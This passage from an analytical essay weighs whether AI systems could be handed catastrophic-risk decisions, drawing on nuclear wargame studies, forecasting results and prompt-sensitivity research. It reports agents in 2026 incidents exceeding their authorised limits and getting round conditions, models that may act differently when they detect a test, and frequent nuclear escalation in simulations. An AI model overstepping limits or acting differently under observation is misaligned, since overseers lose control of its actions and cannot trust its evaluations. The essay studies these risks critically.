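Models also differ greatly in how they treat cooperative and exploitative opponents. *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) describes an earlier tournament that Payne ran with Baptiste Alloui-Cros, in which models repeatedly chose whether to cooperate with an opponent or exploit it. Over nearly 32,000 decisions, Google's Gemini took advantage of cooperative opponents, while OpenAI's models kept cooperating even with opponents that exploited them. If rival states each handed their security to a different AI system,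 the systems could face much the same problem of trust that the governments face now. A single world authority would avoid this problem but would bring the dangers that Bostrom describes.

### Simulated wars

*Human vs. Machine* (2024), by Lamparth and colleagues, compared language models with national-security experts in a wargame between the United States and China. The models and the experts agreed on about half of the 21 possible actions. On the others they differed systematically, and the models' aggressiveness varied with the model and how the researchers used it. Asking a model to write out a team's discussion gave different results from asking it directly what the team would do. The discussions it wrote contained little real exchange between the players, which matters because disagreement within a team is one way that people catch mistakes.

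In Payne's own experiment, published in February 2026, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash led rival nuclear-armed superpowers through 21 simulated crises. Every turn, each side announced what it intended to do, then chose an action without seeing the other's choice. The 30 options ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war. The simulation occasionally replaced a choice with a more violent one to represent an accident, and only the side whose choice was replaced knew.

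| Share of its games in which the model: | Claude Sonnet 4 | Gemini 3 Flash | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| used tactical nuclear weapons | 86% | 79% | 64% |
| went as far as threatening a strategic nuclear attack | 64% | 29% | 36% |
| reached all-out nuclear war | 0% | 7% | 14% |

Gemini deliberately chose all-out war by the fourth turn of one game. GPT-5.2 reached it twice, both times because an accident escalated an already extreme choice.

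None of the three models made a concession at any point in the tournament, even when losing, although the list of actions included eight concessions, ranging from a minimal one to complete surrender. Human leaders did better in October 1962, when Khrushchev withdrew his missiles from Cuba and Kennedy secretly agreed to remove American ones from Turkey.

GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17% of its games without a time limit and in every game with one. Payne notes that only particular scenarios had deadlines, so he can't fully separate the effect of the deadlines from that of the scenarios' other features. Still, restraint in a test without time pressure may not carry over to an emergency.

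The models sometimes identified a danger and then failed to allow for it. In one game, Gemini wrote in its reasoning that GPT-5.2's empty threats might be hiding a real strike. It still predicted another threat, and GPT-5.2's attack ended the game.

Payne's game may exaggerate how dangerous the models are. Every game had a winner, so a model that gave ground to avoid a war would probably have lost. The description of one of the two fictional powers also included a risk-tolerant leadership style. Because no people played, we don't know how often humans would have used nuclear weapons under the same rules.

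*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) found much more restraint. It gave eight models, again including GPT-5.2, 76 crisis scenarios and asked for a single recommendation, ranging from no escalation to the use of nuclear weapons. Every model recommended nuclear use in fewer than 2% of its answers, though it recommended nuclear threats in 8% to 22%.

Part of the gap between the two studies is simple arithmetic. Payne's games lasted about 16 turns on average. Even a 2% chance of nuclear use on each turn would add up to

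$$1-(1-0.02)^{16} \approx 0.28$$

or 28% per game. That is still far below the 64% to 86% in Payne's tournament, so the provocations, the deadlines or the wish to win probably account for the rest. A successor in charge of nuclear weapons would have to make such decisions again and again against an opponent who responded, which is closer to Payne's design than to a questionnaire.

Jensen and colleagues also had no human answers for comparison. Americans look far worse in Sagan and Valentino's survey about bombing an Iranian city, but that survey described only one war and offered only two options. The restraint of real leaders since 1945 is a more relevant comparison.

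### Forecasting

AI systems have improved fastest at forecasting. In February 2026 Metaculus (2026), which runs forecasting competitions, said its professional forecasters were still ahead of AI models and projected that the models would overtake them by mid-2027. In July the Forecasting Research Institute found that AI systems had probably caught up with superforecasters on ForecastBench, its regularly updated set of questions. On 5 September an AI system won the Metaculus Cup for the first time, against hundreds of entrants, and two other AI systems came second and fifth, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*.

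This is an achievement because superforecasters set a high standard. A 2015 study by Barbara Mellers and colleagues found that superforecasters could predict events 300 days away about as reliably as ordinary forecasters could predict events 60 days away.

But Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026) explains that catching up means only that the difference on ForecastBench was not statistically significant, and it compares the tournament results to exhibition matches. Its author works with Preseen, a company that builds AI forecasters, so he has no obvious reason to play down their success. The winner of a single tournament with hundreds of entrants has also usually been both lucky and skilful.

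AI forecasters have two advantages that should last. They can do a person's week of research in half an hour. Their developers can also have them forecast past events using only the information available beforehand, compare the forecasts with what happened, adjust the systems and run the same questions again. This gives them far more practice than a human can get in a lifetime, but it can't prepare them for an existential catastrophe in the same way, because there are no past cases to practise on.

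To prevent a catastrophe, people need conditional forecasts, such as how much the risk would fall if governments banned research on mirror cells. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones when the Forecasting Research Institute tested them about a year earlier. Experts consulted for the article expected gradual improvement and thought the systems were still behind the best superforecasters.

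Even if an AI system beat every superforecaster, it would be just as hard to know whether to trust its estimates of extinction risk as it is to know whether to trust theirs. In the 2022 tournament, accuracy on short-term questions was almost no help in deciding whose long-term estimates to trust, and there is no obvious reason this would be different for a machine. Good AI forecasts of outbreaks, wars or new technology could still help officials act earlier, and they could check these forecasts against events.

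### Agents that exceed their authority

In several incidents in 2026, AI agents went beyond what people had authorised them to do. This weakness is different from poor judgement, because an agent might forecast well and still ignore a limit on its authority. Suppose a government lets an AI system close any laboratory in the world, but only after two independent sensors have detected a dangerous virus. That condition offers no protection if the system can get round it and act without waiting for the second sensor.

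We don't know how often agents would exceed their authority if they had the final say, because the incidents happened in other circumstances. But the rate would have to be extremely low. If an agent exceeded its authority in one decision in a thousand, and people entrusted it with a hundred irreversible decisions, the chance of at least one breach would be about 10%. It would be safer to enforce important limits from outside the agent, for instance with a lock that needs a human key, but then people would be keeping part of the final say.

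### Prompts, tests and copies

Small changes in a question can change a language model's answer. Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, found that even relabelling two options from "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)" could change the answer, and concluded that earlier findings about models' moral judgements were unreliable. Jensen and colleagues gave a model each crisis prompt five times, changing only the order of the options. The model gave the same answer all five times for only 43% of the prompts, and for 24% it chose a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others.

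People are inconsistent too, and give different estimates of extinction risk when they answer a survey in odds instead of percentages. The models' sensitivity to wording therefore doesn't prove that they are worse than people, but it means that we can learn little from a single test about how a model will decide in a real crisis.

A model may also detect that it is being tested. Payne's invented superpowers look like fiction, and a model that treats them as fiction might choose the boldest move because it makes a better story. Another model might behave unusually well because it has learned that developers look for bad behaviour. Tests could therefore overestimate or underestimate the danger. A more realistic scenario would solve this problem only if the model couldn't distinguish it from a real situation.

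Using several copies of one model as independent checks is also risky. Suppose a copy wrongly confirms a missile warning one time in ten, and three copies vote. If their errors are independent, the majority is wrong with probability

$$3 \times 0.1^2 \times 0.9 + 0.1^3 = 0.028$$

or 2.8%. If they all make the same mistakes, the majority is wrong 10% of the time, and the two extra copies add nothing. Real copies are probably somewhere in between. A vote can even out the random variation that Jensen and colleagues found between runs, but it can't remove a bias that every copy learned in training. During the false alarm of 1979, officers were able to correct the display because they had other sensors to look at. Copies of one model would need separate sources of information too, and ideally a different model to disagree with them.

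### Today's systems and the imagined successors

Supporters of a handover can reasonably say that they never meant to put the tested systems in charge. Larger models showed less omission bias than smaller ones, and AI forecasters went from trailing the professionals to winning the Metaculus Cup in about seven months. By late 2026 companies had released more capable models than those Payne or Jensen and colleagues tested. Future systems may not have the same weaknesses.

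Greater capability won't necessarily fix all of these problems, though. The bias towards "no" seems to come from chatbot training, so a more capable model trained the same way could keep it. Gemini lost to GPT-5.2 even though it had mentioned the danger in its reasoning, so an inability to see the danger wasn't the cause.

The tests are also very short compared with the job of preventing existential catastrophe. The models that Jensen and colleagues tested answered one question at a time, and the longest of Payne's games lasted 40 turns. Goertzel's proposed AI Nanny would be in charge for up to 200 years.
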